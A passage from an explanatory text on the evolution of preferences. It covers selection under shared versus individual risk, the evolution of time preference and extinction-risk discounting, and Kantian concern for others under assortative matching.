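With outcomes of 0.5 and 2, the growth rate is 0.223 when risk is individual and 0 when it is shared. Individual risk averages out within each generation, before the logarithm applies, whereas shared risk can average out only across generations, after each has already multiplied or shrunk the population. The growth rate under shared risk is lower whenever the two outcomes differ, because the logarithm rises more and more slowly. Robson's 1996 result rests on this reasoning, and the same arithmetic applies to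 investors who keep reinvesting all their wealth.

The average can be badly misleading when risk is shared. After 100 generations, the expected size of the type with shared risk is 4.9 billion times its original size, the same as with individual risk. But this average depends on a few very lucky histories. The type needs at least 67 good generations out of 100 to grow that much, and the chance of this is less than one in 2,000. In nearly three-quarters of histories, it ends up between roughly a thousandth of its original size and a thousand times that size.

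If the alternative is 1.1 offspring for certain, selection should therefore favour taking the gamble when the risk is individual and refusing it when the risk is shared. The same holds for food. With the square-root curve, an individual gamble between 1 and 9 units of food is as good as 4 units for certain, but a shared one is only as good as 3.

Economists measure aversion to small gambles by −f″/f′, which compares how sharply the curve bends with how steeply it rises. Robson and Samuelson (2019) show in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that, in general, this measure increases by f′/f when the whole population shares the same risk. For the square-root curve, both terms equal 1/(2r), so sharing the risk doubles the agent's aversion to it.

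### Caring about other people's luck

In ordinary expected utility theory, an agent that cares only about its own payoff needs to know only the odds of each possible payoff. Robson's result implies that the agent should also consider whether its good and bad luck coincide with everyone else's. If others average half an offspring each, one offspring makes up four times as large a share of the next generation as it would if they averaged two.

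The economist Philip Curry developed this point in 2001. In his model, individuals choose the gamble that is best for them given the gambles everyone else is taking, and the type that comes to dominate maximises its own offspring divided by the average number of offspring that the others have. If everyone else shares a draw of 0.5 or 2, an individual who shares it too always matches the average, so its ratio is 1. An individual with a separate draw expects 1.25 offspring whatever the others draw. This is 2.5 times the average when they draw 0.5 and 0.625 times the average when they draw 2, so its mean ratio is about 1.56.

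Economists call the resulting preference *correlation aversion*. If everyone's odds stay fixed, the agent prefers to be less likely to win when others win and lose when others lose. Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny showed in 1980 that this is equivalent to valuing an extra unit for oneself less when others have more. Such an agent takes account of what others get, but not out of kindness, since it values its own successes most when others fail.

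### Why cautious and bold individuals might coexist

Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, doubt that our ancestors could have followed Curry's rule, because following it would have required knowing what the rest of the population was doing. They propose that a population could cope with shared risk simply by containing people with different tastes for risk.

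In one example, everyone can either have one offspring for certain or join a shared gamble, in which all participants have 4 offspring or all have 0.25, with equal chances. If everyone joins, typical growth is zero, because one good generation and one bad one cancel out. If everyone refuses, growth is also zero. But if half of them join, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a good generation and by 0.625 in a bad one, so it typically grows by 25 per cent per generation.

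No individual can hedge like this alone, because it has to choose one option. Each could choose by tossing its own coin, but it would then have to prefer the toss to both options, which an agent that maximises expected utility never does. If some individuals are bolder than others, the population can divide between the options while each individual picks the one it prefers.

Heller and Nehama work out the best range of tastes for risk. The boldest individual should value a shared gamble at its ordinary average, and the most cautious at its harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/y over the possible outcomes y. In the example, the boldest would give up the gamble for no fewer than 2.125 certain offspring, while the most cautious would accept 0.47. Their relative risk aversion is 0 and 2 respectively, compared with 1 for an agent with logarithmic utility. In a simulation of 10.7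 million choices, the best population with uniform tastes was one in which everyone had a relative risk aversion of 1, and its growth factor was 2.1 per cent below the best possible. A population with values spread evenly between 0 and 2 was only 0.14 per cent below.

The argument requires a single genetic type to produce both cautious and bold individuals. If caution and boldness were inherited separately, cautious and bold individuals would be rival types, and neither type would benefit from the other as a hedge. If one type does produce both, differences within a family are part of what selection favoured, and a theorist should not assume that selection will eventually remove them.

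Heller and Nehama find some support in a 2001 study by Halek and Eisenhauer, who used life insurance data to estimate that about 80 per cent of the people studied had a relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. This is fairly weak evidence, because the model is about offspring and the data are about money. Heller and Nehama acknowledge that the predicted range for money shifts upwards if extra consumption adds less and less to the number of offspring. Their model also has only one risky option in each generation, and they leave open how a population should divide itself among several.

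### The dispute over continuous time

In a 2017 article, Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes challenged the contrast between individual and shared risk. Robson's model advances one generation at a time, while theirs runs in continuous time. In their model, individuals can reproduce at any moment, and their chances of reproducing or dying do not depend on age. Selection is then neutral toward shared risk as well as individual risk.

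Suppose a type grows at either 2 or 6 per cent a year, continuously compounded. If the risk is individual, half of the carriers reproduce at each rate at any moment, and the type grows at 4 per cent. If the risk is shared, the whole type grows at 2 per cent half the time and at 6 per cent the other half, so its long-run growth rate is again 4 per cent. Its growth is much less steady than under individual risk, but it ends up at about the same size.

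Robson and Samuelson reply that the two results are mathematically consistent and differ in the riskless alternative used for comparison. Doubling and halving are growth factors of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. As continuous growth rates they are +0.693 and −0.693, which average zero. A shared gamble between doubling and halving is worse than a certain growth factor of 1.25 and exactly as good as a certain growth rate of zero.

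It remains to decide which description fits the lives of real organisms. Robson and Samuelson argue that age matters, because newborns cannot reproduce. In a model with a delay of M years before fertility begins and a constant birth rate μ afterwards, the growth rate before deaths, λ, satisfies

μ = λe^(λM).

If the delay before fertility, M, is zero, the growth rate before deaths, λ, equals the birth rate, μ, and shared risk is neutral, as Robatto and Szentes found. If M is positive, each further increase in μ raises λ by less, so a good spell adds less to growth than an equally large bad spell subtracts. Suppose M is 15 years and μ averages 0.1 births a year, counting only daughters. If μ stays at 0.1, λ is 4.84 per cent a year. If μ alternates between long spells at 0.05 and 0.15, λ averages 4.59 per cent. Over a century, a type that avoided this shared risk would increase its numbers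 by about 28 per cent relative to a type that did not. At these values, Robson and Samuelson calculate a relative risk aversion of 0.66 towards shared risks in the birth rate. The delay before fertility works much like the length of a generation in the original model, and if all reproduction happened at a single age, the logarithmic rule would apply in full.

Robson and Samuelson find that small, rare shared shocks can speed up population growth if they affect fertility only at young ages. Faster growth makes the young a larger share of the population, so more individuals are at the affected age when times are good. In a simple case with constant birth and death rates, such shocks speed up growth if they affect ages below the population's average and slow it if they affect ages above. Shared shocks to death rates can also speed up growth, but the result depends heavily on whether they are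 modeled as changes in the death rate or in the chance of survival.

From this they predict that young adults will be more willing than older people to take shared risks with their income, for example by owning stocks. The derivation assumes that people cannot save and that each extra unit of income adds the same amount to fertility. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that willingness to take risks declines with age, but did not look at stocks separately. Another, by John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes, found that people did not gradually move out of stocks as they aged, although some older people sold all of theirs around the time they began drawing on their savings.

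Robson and Robalino think theory cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which model best describes our ancestors' lives. They therefore look at whether people today are more averse to shared risks than to individual ones.

### An experiment with boxes and a laser

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested this in the laboratory in 2024. They adapted a task from *The "bomb" risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013), in which people collect up to 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb. In the new version, a subject stacks up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fires at a random height. The subject earns a fixed sum for every box if the laser misses the stack, and nothing if it hits. A risk-neutral subject will stack 25 boxes, and a more cautious one will stack fewer.

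Every subject did the task alone and also in one of three social versions. Robson and Robalino give these results:

| Version | What the subject chooses | How payoffs are linked | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Their own stack | No link | 19.5 boxes on average |
| Leader | One height for themselves and 30 others | All 31 win or lose together | Less than solo |
| Shared laser | Their own stack, after seeing those of 30 others | The subject tends to lose when others do | Less than solo |
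| Opposite luck | The same, but their own stack hangs from the ceiling | The subject tends to lose when others win | Slightly more than solo, but not significantly |

For any number of boxes, the subject's own odds are the same in all four versions, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would choose the same number each time.

Another possible explanation for the caution in the leader version is that people dislike gambling with other people's money. Subjects in the shared-laser version did not have that responsibility, but they were still cautious. However, they could see what others had chosen and might have copied them. Subjects in the opposite-luck version also saw the others' stacks but did not become more cautious, so merely seeing other people's choices cannot explain the caution in the shared-laser version.

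The size of the effect is less clear. Robson and Robalino fit each subject's choices with a utility function of the form xʳ, where x is money and a lower r means more caution. The average r was 0.738 in the solo task, and they report that it fell by 0.0118 in the leader version. Near the average choice, that fall changes the choice by only about a fifth of a box, so either the effect is very small or the figure is a misprint. They describe the fall as statistically significant and about as large as the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

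Robalino is an author of both the experiment and this account of it, so independent replication would be valuable. The theory also predicts that people will take more risk in the opposite-luck version, but the experiment did not clearly show this. Even a firm finding of correlation aversion would not establish its cause. People who wanted to finish ahead of the others in the room might make the same choices, since a win is worth more to them when the others lose. The evolutionary argument applies to risks shared with a large part of the population, and 30 strangers are a negligible part of it, so Oprea and Robalino must assume that people evolved a rule of thumb that also operates in small groups.

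Psychologists have found that people tolerate risks much better when they feel able to influence the outcome. Robson and Samuelson suggest that people may use this feeling of control as a rule of thumb, taking it as a sign that a risk is individual rather than shared. An apparently irrational fear of uncontrollable risks would then be a useful fear of shared ones. The laser experiment did not test this, because subjects had no control over the laser in any version.

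### Telling the two kinds of risk apart

A list of one agent's possible outcomes and their probabilities looks the same whether the risk is shared or individual, so the two are easy to confuse. A theorist who mistakes a shared risk for an individual one will average offspring directly and predict agents that are too bold. The reverse mistake is to apply the logarithm to every gamble and conclude that selection made people cautious about all of them. The logarithm can explain a hunter's caution only if his luck coincides with other hunters' luck. Otherwise, the caution has to come from the curve that links food to offspring.

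The most direct way to check whether carriers share a risk is to measure how much the type's average number of offspring varies from one generation to the next. In the first example, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.75. If 10,000 carriers draw separately, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.0075. If they share a draw, it remains 0.75, however many carriers there are. Without such data, a theorist can look for common causes of bad luck, such as weather, disease or dependence on the same prey.

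Many risks are partly shared, and even a weak correlation between individuals' outcomes can matter. Suppose that good and bad generations are equally common, and that 66 per cent of carriers have the better outcome in good generations and 34 per cent in bad ones. Each individual still has even odds overall, and the correlation between any two carriers' outcomes is only about 0.1. But the type now multiplies by 1.49 in good generations and 1.01 in bad ones, and its typical growth over 100 generations falls from 4.9 billion-fold to about 750 million-fold.

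The check also has to cover all carriers of the type. A drought in one valley is a shared risk for a type that lives only there, but it mostly averages out for a type scattered across a thousand valleys with unrelated weather. Risk averages out less for a new mutant with only a dozen carriers. Even with independent draws, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Such a type can die out through bad luck alone, and the formula for individual risk describes it well only after it has spread.

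## Deriving patience

The age at which individuals reproduce affects how fast their type grows, so selection also acts on how they weigh the present against the future. Suppose every mother of one type has two surviving daughters at age 20, while every mother of another has two at age 30. After 60 years, the early type has doubled three times and the late type only twice. If each mother had one daughter instead of two, neither type would grow, and reproducing earlier would give no growth advantage. But a female who waits may die before reproducing, which favors earlier reproduction whether or not the population is growing.

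Economists measure impatience by the *rate of time preference*, the yearly rate at which an agent discounts later benefits. An agent with a rate of 5 per cent values a benefit due in a year at about 95 per cent of the same benefit today. The models derive this rate from birth and death rates.

### Growth plus mortality

Robson and Robalino consider a population in which individuals can reproduce at three ages, having x₁, x₂ and x₃ offspring on average at each age respectively. Newborns survive to the first age with probability S₀, and adults survive to the second and third with probabilities S₁ and S₂. The type grows by a factor λ each period.

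To find λ, count the individuals who will be at the first age next period, and call their number N. If growth is steady, there are N/λ individuals at that age now. There are S₁N/λ² at the second age and S₁S₂N/λ³ at the third, because the older groups come from earlier, smaller generations and some of their members have died. Multiplying each group by its births and by S₀ must give N, and dividing by N gives the *Euler-Lotka equation*:

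1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³.

Suppose the ages are ten years apart, every survival probability is 0.8, and average births are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The equation then holds when λ is 1.2, and its three terms are 1/3, 4/9 and 2/9. If an individual has 0.2 fewer births at the first age, it needs 0.3 more at the second to keep the type growing at the same rate. In general, a birth at one age is worth λ/S births at the next, which here is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Taking logarithms gives

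rate of time preference = ln λ − ln S = population growth + mortality.

In the example this is 0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405 per ten years, or about 4.1 per cent a year.

The biologist R. A. Fisher anticipated much of this in 1930. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, he described a population's growth rate as the interest rate at which a newborn's expected offspring have a present value of one. He also noticed that populations seem to grow much more slowly than money earns interest, a difficulty that later theorists had to address.

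Robson and Samuelson (2008) point out in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that a change in the death rate alone leaves impatience unchanged, because growth falls by as much as mortality rises. If survival in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.67 at every age, the population stops growing, but λ/S is still 1.5. When mortality is the same at all ages, the rate of time preference is the rate at which the type would grow if nobody died.

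These calculations compare births at different ages, but people mostly trade off food and effort. If births at each age depend on what the individual consumes at that age, the same weights apply to consumption. The best plan then maximises a discounted sum of each period's contribution to fertility, the form economists usually assume for preferences over time.

### How foragers could express patience

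Hunter-gatherers have to eat most food soon after they get it, and they have no banks, which raises the question of how selection could have acted on their patience. Robson and Robalino answer that people of different ages can exchange food even if nobody can store it. Among the Ache of Paraguay and other peoples who were still foraging in the twentieth century, children eat far more than they produce and adults produce far more than they eat. Adults in effect lend the young food while they learn to hunt and gather. Adult chimpanzees give their young very little food beyond mother's milk.

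In the three-age example, there are 1.5 individuals at the first age for every one at the second. If each younger individual gives up a unit of food, each older one can receive 1.5 units. Someone who gives when young and receives when older therefore earns an implicit return of 50 per cent over ten years, which exactly offsets their impatience. If food affects fertility equally at every age, the type grows fastest when everyone pools their food and divides it equally. People would then consume the same amount throughout adult life even though they discount the future, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they do not.

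Individual impatience could show itself in smaller choices. Robson and Robalino mention bows and arrows, which were private property even among the relatively egalitarian Ache. A man who spends a day making a good bow gives up something now for more meat later. Foragers therefore had opportunities to express patience, but the example doesn't establish how strongly selection acted on their choices.

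### The discount from sexual reproduction

Some investments benefit the investor's children instead of the investor. Rogers (1994), in the paper that Robson and Szentes later criticised, asked when a gene that encouraged such investments would spread. Suppose a rare gene inclines mothers to give up something for a daughter. The daughter has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, so the gene spreads only if she gains more than twice what her mother loses.

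To turn this into a yearly rate, Rogers considered a benefit that arrives one generation later, when the daughter is as old as her mother is now. Both then have the same expected future births, so only relatedness and population growth distinguish the two benefits. If T is the length of a generation and ρ is the population's growth rate, the mother should discount at

(ln 2)/T + ρ.

With a generation of 28 years and no growth, this is about 2.5 per cent a year. Rogers used 28.9 years, from Taiwanese records of 1906, and got 2.4 per cent. He argued that this should also be the long-run interest rate after inflation, and thought it agreed reasonably well with actual rates.

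The halving depends on who receives the benefit. A mother has reason to halve the value of a benefit that goes to her daughter, even today, but not of a later benefit she keeps for herself. A grandchild carries a quarter of her genes, so a benefit two generations away is quartered, which again gives a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a year. A clone carries all its parent's genes, so the term ln 2 becomes ln 1, which is zero. In a population of constant size, a parent that reproduced by cloning would value a later benefit to its offspring as much as an equal one to itself now.

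Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, reached the result without halving. Their agents act as if they maximise the undiscounted sum of well-being per head over present and future generations. They therefore follow the golden rule of saving, which Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, describes as the saving rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations. He notes that people in developed Western countries save well below that rate. Rogers says his result differs from Hansson and Stuart's because they assume that parents and offspring are genetically identical.

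People sometimes confuse Rogers's paper with Hansson and Stuart's. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) credits Hansson and Stuart with a discount of a factor of two per generation and with the finding that young men are especially impatient. Both results are in Rogers's paper, and he says that Hansson and Stuart did not model time preference within a lifetime. Their model leaves out the cause of the factor-of-two discount.

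Rogers derived the age pattern from historical records of births and deaths, allowing each benefit to go to whichever living relative would add most to the investor's genetic success. In the calculation using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, a woman of 20 discounts the future at 5.9 per cent a year for the first five years, 5.0 per cent for the next five, and only 1.2 and 0.7 per cent for the two five-year periods after that. A benefit due when she is 40 is therefore worth about 53 per cent as much to her as the same benefit now. Children discount the near future much less than young adults do, and older adults fall in between. Changing life expectancy from 20 to 80 years barely alters the results, because Rogers assumes a constant population, in which more deaths must be matched by more births.

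Robson and Szentes accept that a relatedness of one half matters, but reject Rogers's interest rate. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter to receive the savings at 20, and a mother of 30 could save for hers to receive them at 30. Because a daughter's relatedness to her mother is one half, the savings must double to justify the sacrifice, which requires interest of 3.5 per cent a year over 20 years and 2.3 per cent over 30. At 2.5 per cent, saving is not worthwhile for the younger mother and is more than worthwhile for the older one. No single rate can make mothers of all ages indifferent to saving, so relatedness alone cannot determine the market rate.

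Robson and Szentes also construct an example in which parents save for their offspring, but the offspring use the savings at a younger age than the parents set them aside. In this example, transfers of Rogers's kind are zero, and the rate of exchange between parent and child depends on how food affects survival at each age. Rogers also measures an individual's value by its expected number of offspring, as if all offspring were equally valuable. Robson and Szentes show that this leads to too little saving when some offspring inherit more than others. Rogers also leaves out the chance that a child will die before receiving what its mother has saved.

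The 2.5 per cent figure is therefore best treated as the discount for one particular transfer. In the later paper *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (2012), Robson, Szentes and Iantchev model parents dividing resources between their own survival and their offspring, with a measure of reproductive value that allows for these differences. They find that younger people may well be "too impatient" and older people "too patient", so the age pattern may be more robust than the interest rate.

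### Why mortality predicts too little impatience

Human population growth must have been extremely slow over most of our evolution. Growth of 0.01 per cent a year for 1.8 million years would have multiplied the population by about 10⁷⁸. If ln λ is practically zero, the formula reduces to the mortality rate. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, based on modern hunter-gatherers, that yearly mortality during human evolution ranged from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty.

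People usually seem to be less patient than that. Economists commonly put the rate at about 5 per cent in models of whole economies, and some studies of individuals have found 12 to 20 per cent. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments with a mean of about 33 per cent a year, although the estimates vary enormously. Robson and Robalino doubt that the highest experimental figures describe behaviour outside the laboratory, so they try to explain a rate of about 5 per cent.

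### Rare catastrophes

Robson and Samuelson suggest that our ancestors' numbers grew quickly for long periods and then collapsed. Suppose two types grow at 5.5 and 5 per cent a year between disasters, and each disaster kills half of both. Each disaster leaves their ratio unchanged, so the faster type keeps gaining. Disasters can therefore hold long-run growth at zero without removing the advantage of early births.

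Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives an extreme version. Each year, a population either doubles or dies out entirely, with odds that keep its expected size constant. Patience makes no difference once the population dies out, so selection can act only in the histories where the population keeps doubling. In those histories, delaying a benefit by one year halves its value.

For a more realistic calculation, Robson and Robalino use birth rates from the Ache. They assume that women have 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45 and that nobody dies before 45. The Euler-Lotka equation then becomes

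1 = 0.15/λ¹⁵ + 0.15/λ¹⁶ + … + 0.15/λ⁴⁵,

which gives λ = 1.057, or growth of about 5.5 per cent a year. This is also the rate of time preference.

Deaths must cancel this growth in the long run. Let ordinary mortality be 2 per cent a year, and let a catastrophe strike in any year with probability p, leaving a share s of the population alive. Long-run growth is zero if

0.055 + p ln s − 0.02(1 − p) = 0.

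A 5 per cent yearly chance of losing half the population roughly satisfies this, and so does a 1 per cent chance of losing 97 per cent. The more severe catastrophe adds only about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points because shared losses multiply across generations. An individual would then face an average mortality of about 3 per cent a year and have a rate of time preference of 5.5 per cent. With the milder catastrophe, average mortality is about 4.4 per cent, so much less of the impatience is left unexplained by mortality.

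The mathematics is sound if catastrophes strike all ages equally. The historical claim is much more doubtful. Robson and Robalino point out that events with a yearly chance of 1 per cent might leave no trace in the geological record. Their positive evidence is a genetic study in which Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred that the human ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed there for about 100,000 years.

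One such collapse adds almost nothing to the required total, since a yearly chance of 1 per cent implies about 18,000 catastrophes in 1.8 million years. The explanation also requires rapid growth between disasters, but a population that stays at 1,000 for 100,000 years is not growing. The proposed catastrophes would also make survival precarious. They would average ten per thousand years, but about one millennium in five would have at least thirteen, and three extra catastrophes would leave the population about 37,000 times smaller than it would otherwise be. Local disasters would be less dangerous, but they would add little impatience in a widespread type beyond what average mortality predicts.

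There are other ways to reconcile the numbers. Modern foraging populations often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, and Gurven and Kaplan acknowledge that these groups may be unlike our ancestors. The calculation also uses the same mortality rate for infants and adults. Infant deaths slow population growth without giving mothers a reason to have children sooner, provided that early and late children are equally likely to die. If 40 per cent of newborns died, the same birth rate would imply a rate of time preference of 3.6 per cent instead of 5.5, so catastrophes would have to cancel less growth. Robson and Samuelson have shown that selection could produce more impatience than average mortality predicts, but the evidence does not establish that this happened.

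### Impatience that falls with delay

Many people discount a short delay now much more steeply than an equal delay in the distant future. They may also reverse their choices, as when someone decides on Monday to start a diet the next day, then eats chocolate cake on Tuesday. Economists often describe this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a benefit delayed by t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value. If k is 1 per year, delaying a benefit by a year from now halves its value, but delaying it from year nine to year ten reduces its value by only about 9 per cent.

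Peter Sozou derived a falling discount rate from uncertainty about how quickly an opportunity will disappear. Suppose a store of food is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50 per cent chance of being stolen each day. The chance that it is still there is 75 per cent after one day and 62.5 per cent after two. The first day of waiting reduces the food's expected value by 25 per cent, the second by about 17 per cent and the tenth by only about 0.1 per cent, because food that has lasted nine days is almost certainly in a safe place. If the possible rates of loss follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the discount factor for a delay t is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

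This explains falling impatience but not the reversal of choice in the chocolate cake example. An agent that returns on the ninth day and finds the food still there will value another day's wait as it planned to. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin produced reversals by allowing benefits to arrive early. Suppose a small fruit will ripen by day 10 and a large one by day 12, and each has a one in three chance of ripening on any earlier day. At the start, the expected wait is about three days for either, so an animal should prefer the large fruit. If neither has ripened by day 9, the small one is a day away and the large one is a little over two days away on average. If rivals may take the fruit in the meantime, the animal may now do better to choose the small one.

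In that environment, it is sensible for the animal to change its mind. It becomes a mistake if selection has built in the changing preference and the animal applies it to benefits that cannot arrive early. Robson and Samuelson object that such models mix what an agent wants with what it can get. They would prefer to check first whether a stable desire, combined with a judgement of the risks, explains the behaviour. They also object that both models assume that selection maximises total consumption, without deriving this from population growth, although growth alone can make earlier consumption more valuable. But if animals judge these risks badly, a built-in bias could help them in the same way as the craving for steak that Samuelson and Swinkels describe.

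Robson and Samuelson's model can also produce falling impatience if catastrophes affect different ages differently, but impatience then falls with age rather than with the length of the delay. A person of 20 may discount the next year heavily and the year from 45 to 46 only slightly, and will still discount that later year slightly on reaching 45. The person's preferences therefore do not reverse, and Rogers's age pattern avoids reversals for the same reason. The discount rate can also rise with age in Robson and Samuelson's model, if shared shocks affect newborns differently according to their parents' ages.

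### Extinction risk

Growiec and Prettner ask how the chance of human extinction should affect patience. In their model, each individual has a yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out. They then compare agents who care about different things. For a constant population, the value of a benefit one year away, as a share of its value now, is:

- (1 − M)(1 − m) for someone who cares only about themselves
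- 1 − M for someone who cares equally about all members of their family line
- (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α) for a genetic lineage, where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects the genes lost through sexual reproduction.

If m is 2 per cent, M is 0.1 per cent and α is 0.5, the three discount rates are about 2.1, 0.1 and 1.1 per cent. Descendants can at least partly replace an individual who dies, but extinction leaves no descendants, so extinction risk counts in full for every agent.

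This result concerns what agents with given aims should do if they know the risk. It does not show that selection made people discount for extinction. If everyone dies, no type survives to benefit from having been more impatient.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, whether because of climate change, pandemics or artificial intelligence, they will, paradoxically, care less about the future and invest less in preventing extinction. For someone who values the whole family line, raising M from 0.1 to 1 per cent reduces the present value of a benefit in 50 years from 95 to 61 per cent of its immediate value. That weakens the case for many long-term projects, but projects that prevent extinction also lower M. Growiec and Prettner treat these projects as an exception, even though their paradox is about investment in preventing extinction.

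In the model, if every year is equally good, a family line with a yearly risk M of dying out can expect 1/M years. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of that risk are unavoidable and people can remove the rest. Doing so raises the expected future from 500 years to 1,000 if the total risk is 0.2 per cent, and from 100 years to 1,000 if it is 1 per cent. The larger danger makes prevention more valuable, provided that people believe it will work. The paradox is more convincing when they can remove only a small part of a large risk. Cutting M from 1 to 0.9 per cent adds only about 11 years, while an equal cut from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent adds 500.

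## Deriving concern for others when motives are hidden

In Rogers's model of patience, a mother values her daughter's gain half as much as her own, because the daughter has a 50% chance of carrying the same gene. Theorists have derived similar concern between siblings, neighbours and business partners. They usually start from a case much less favourable to such concern, in which strangers meet at random and cannot see one another's motives.

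### Strangers in a large population

Hidden motives affect an individual's material payoff only by influencing what that individual does, whereas visible motives can also influence what other people do. In a large population with random meetings, a rare mutant with hidden motives nearly always meets residents, who treat it exactly as they treat one another. The most successful mutant is therefore the one that maximises its own material payoff given the residents' behaviour, which is what a self-interested individual does.

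Suppose self-interested residents all play x. No other strategy can earn more against x, or they would have chosen it, so a mutant that plays something else gains nothing. Now suppose the residents have some other desire, which leads them to play a strategy that is not the most profitable reply to itself. Another strategy then earns more against them, and a mutant that simply likes playing that strategy will invade.

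Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo published a result of this kind in 2001, as did Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. Ely and Yilankaya published a more general version with Eddie Dekel in 2007. Ok and Vega-Redondo allow finite populations and groups of any size, but require diminishing returns to each player's own action. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya study pairs in an infinite population who choose among a limited number of acts, possibly at random. Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) covers both kinds of choice, and its extended 2012 version compares the three sets of assumptions.

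The theorem establishes an advantage for self-interest only over rivals who behave differently, and it does not imply that self-interested people will do well. Suppose two people each choose between conventions A and B, earning 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If self-interested residents all choose B and one individual in a hundred is a mutant who chooses A because they like it, the mutant earns 0.03 on average and the residents 0.99. Self-interested strangers can therefore remain stuck with the worse convention indefinitely.

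### When like meets like

Assortment changes these results. The index of assortment, r, is a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a mutant's chance of meeting a resident, both calculated when mutants are extremely rare. Residents then almost always meet other residents, so r is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant.

The index is ½ for full siblings because a child with a rare inherited preference almost certainly has only one parent with that preference, and a sibling has an even chance of inheriting it from that parent. For half-siblings, the index is ¼.

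If a rare mutant plays y among residents who play x, its average material payoff is

(1 − r) · π(y, x) + r · π(y, y).

Alger and Weibull's blend of self-interest and Kantian concern is particularly good at resisting such mutants. An individual with these preferences who plays x against someone who plays y has the utility

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

The first term contains the individual's actual payoff. The second contains the payoff the individual would get if the other player acted the same way. The weight κ runs from 0 (material self-interest) to 1 (pure Kantian concern). "Kantian" refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law, although Kant did not judge maxims by their material payoffs. Alger says the mathematics led to the discovery of these preferences.

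Selection sets κ equal to r because the two expressions above then become the same. Without needing to know that mutants exist, a resident with this utility function chooses the strategy that would give a rare mutant the highest material payoff, so no mutant can do better by choosing a different one.

The formal theorem requires that the residents have only one best reply to their own behaviour, and it again covers only mutants that behave differently from the residents. Alger and Weibull also prove that, conversely, some mutant can invade any type whose behaviour is uniquely determined and differs from what a Kantian with κ = r might do, provided that a taste for any possible strategy can arise by mutation.

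### The prisoner's dilemma among siblings and clones

The prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier shows how much difference this makes. Let x be your chance of cooperating and y the other player's chance. Your material payoff is then

π(x, y) = 1 + 3y − x − xy.

Raising x slightly lowers your actual payoff at the rate 1 + y. If the other player did the same as you, your payoff would be 1 + 2x − x², which rises at the rate 2 − 2x. In equilibrium both players choose the same x, and the weighted loss equals the weighted gain:

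(1 − κ)(1 + x) = κ(2 − 2x), so x = (3κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

If κ is ⅓ or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and nobody cooperates.

| Who meets | κ = r | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-siblings | ¼ | 0 | 1 |
| Full siblings | ½ | ⅓ | 1.56 |
| Clones | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Self-interested siblings would all defect and earn 1 each. A rare mutant that cooperated a third of the time would earn 0.67 with a resident sibling and 1.56 with a mutant sibling. It would average 1.11, more than the residents' 1, so it could invade. Once everyone cooperates a third of the time, residents earn 1.56, more than the average for a mutant that always defects (1.5) or always cooperates (1.33).

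The siblings would do even better if they all cooperated. But a mutant that always defected would then earn 4 from a cooperating sibling and 1 from a defecting one, an average of 2.5, so full cooperation would not last. Only clones cooperate completely in this game, because a clone that defects always meets another defector.

A positive index does not always rule out self-interest. In the half-sibling example, a Kantian with κ = ¼ and a self-interested individual both defect, so selection in this game cannot favour one over the other.

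### Hamilton's rule and altruism

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection could favour helping relatives. In its simplest form, *Hamilton's rule* favours an act that costs the actor c and gives a relative b if

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between them. Kantian concern gives the same answer when costs and benefits simply add up. A Kantian who considers helping counts the whole cost, c, because it will pay that whatever the other does. It counts κ times b, the benefit it would receive if the other helped in the same way. With κ = r it helps exactly when rb exceeds c.

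An altruist reaches the same decision by adding r times the other person's payoff to its own. The altruist and the Kantian also agree in a case from Alger and Weibull, in which one of two people is rich, each is equally likely to be the rich one, and the rich one may share. Suppose the rich person has 9 units, the poor person has 1, and well-being is the logarithm of wealth. A Kantian with κ = ½ gives away 2.33 units, leaving 6.67 for itself and 3.33 for the other. An altruist that weights the other's well-being half as much as its own gives the same amount. Alger and Weibull observe that fairness may motivate the giver, but that selection favours the gift because a type does better if its carriers even out good and bad luck.

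In other situations the two motives lead to different acts. Suppose everyone else follows convention B from the earlier example. An altruist will also choose B, because choosing A would leave both players with nothing. A Kantian with κ = ½ will choose A. Both players would earn 3 if both chose A, and the Kantian gives that payoff half weight, so A is worth 1.5 and B only 1. Against a resident, who follows B, choosing A loses both players the 1 they would have earned, for no gain. Among siblings, however, rare carriers of a taste for A meet one another half the time and average 1.5, while the residents earn 1. Selection therefore favours the Kantian's choice, whereas altruism would keep the siblings at B.

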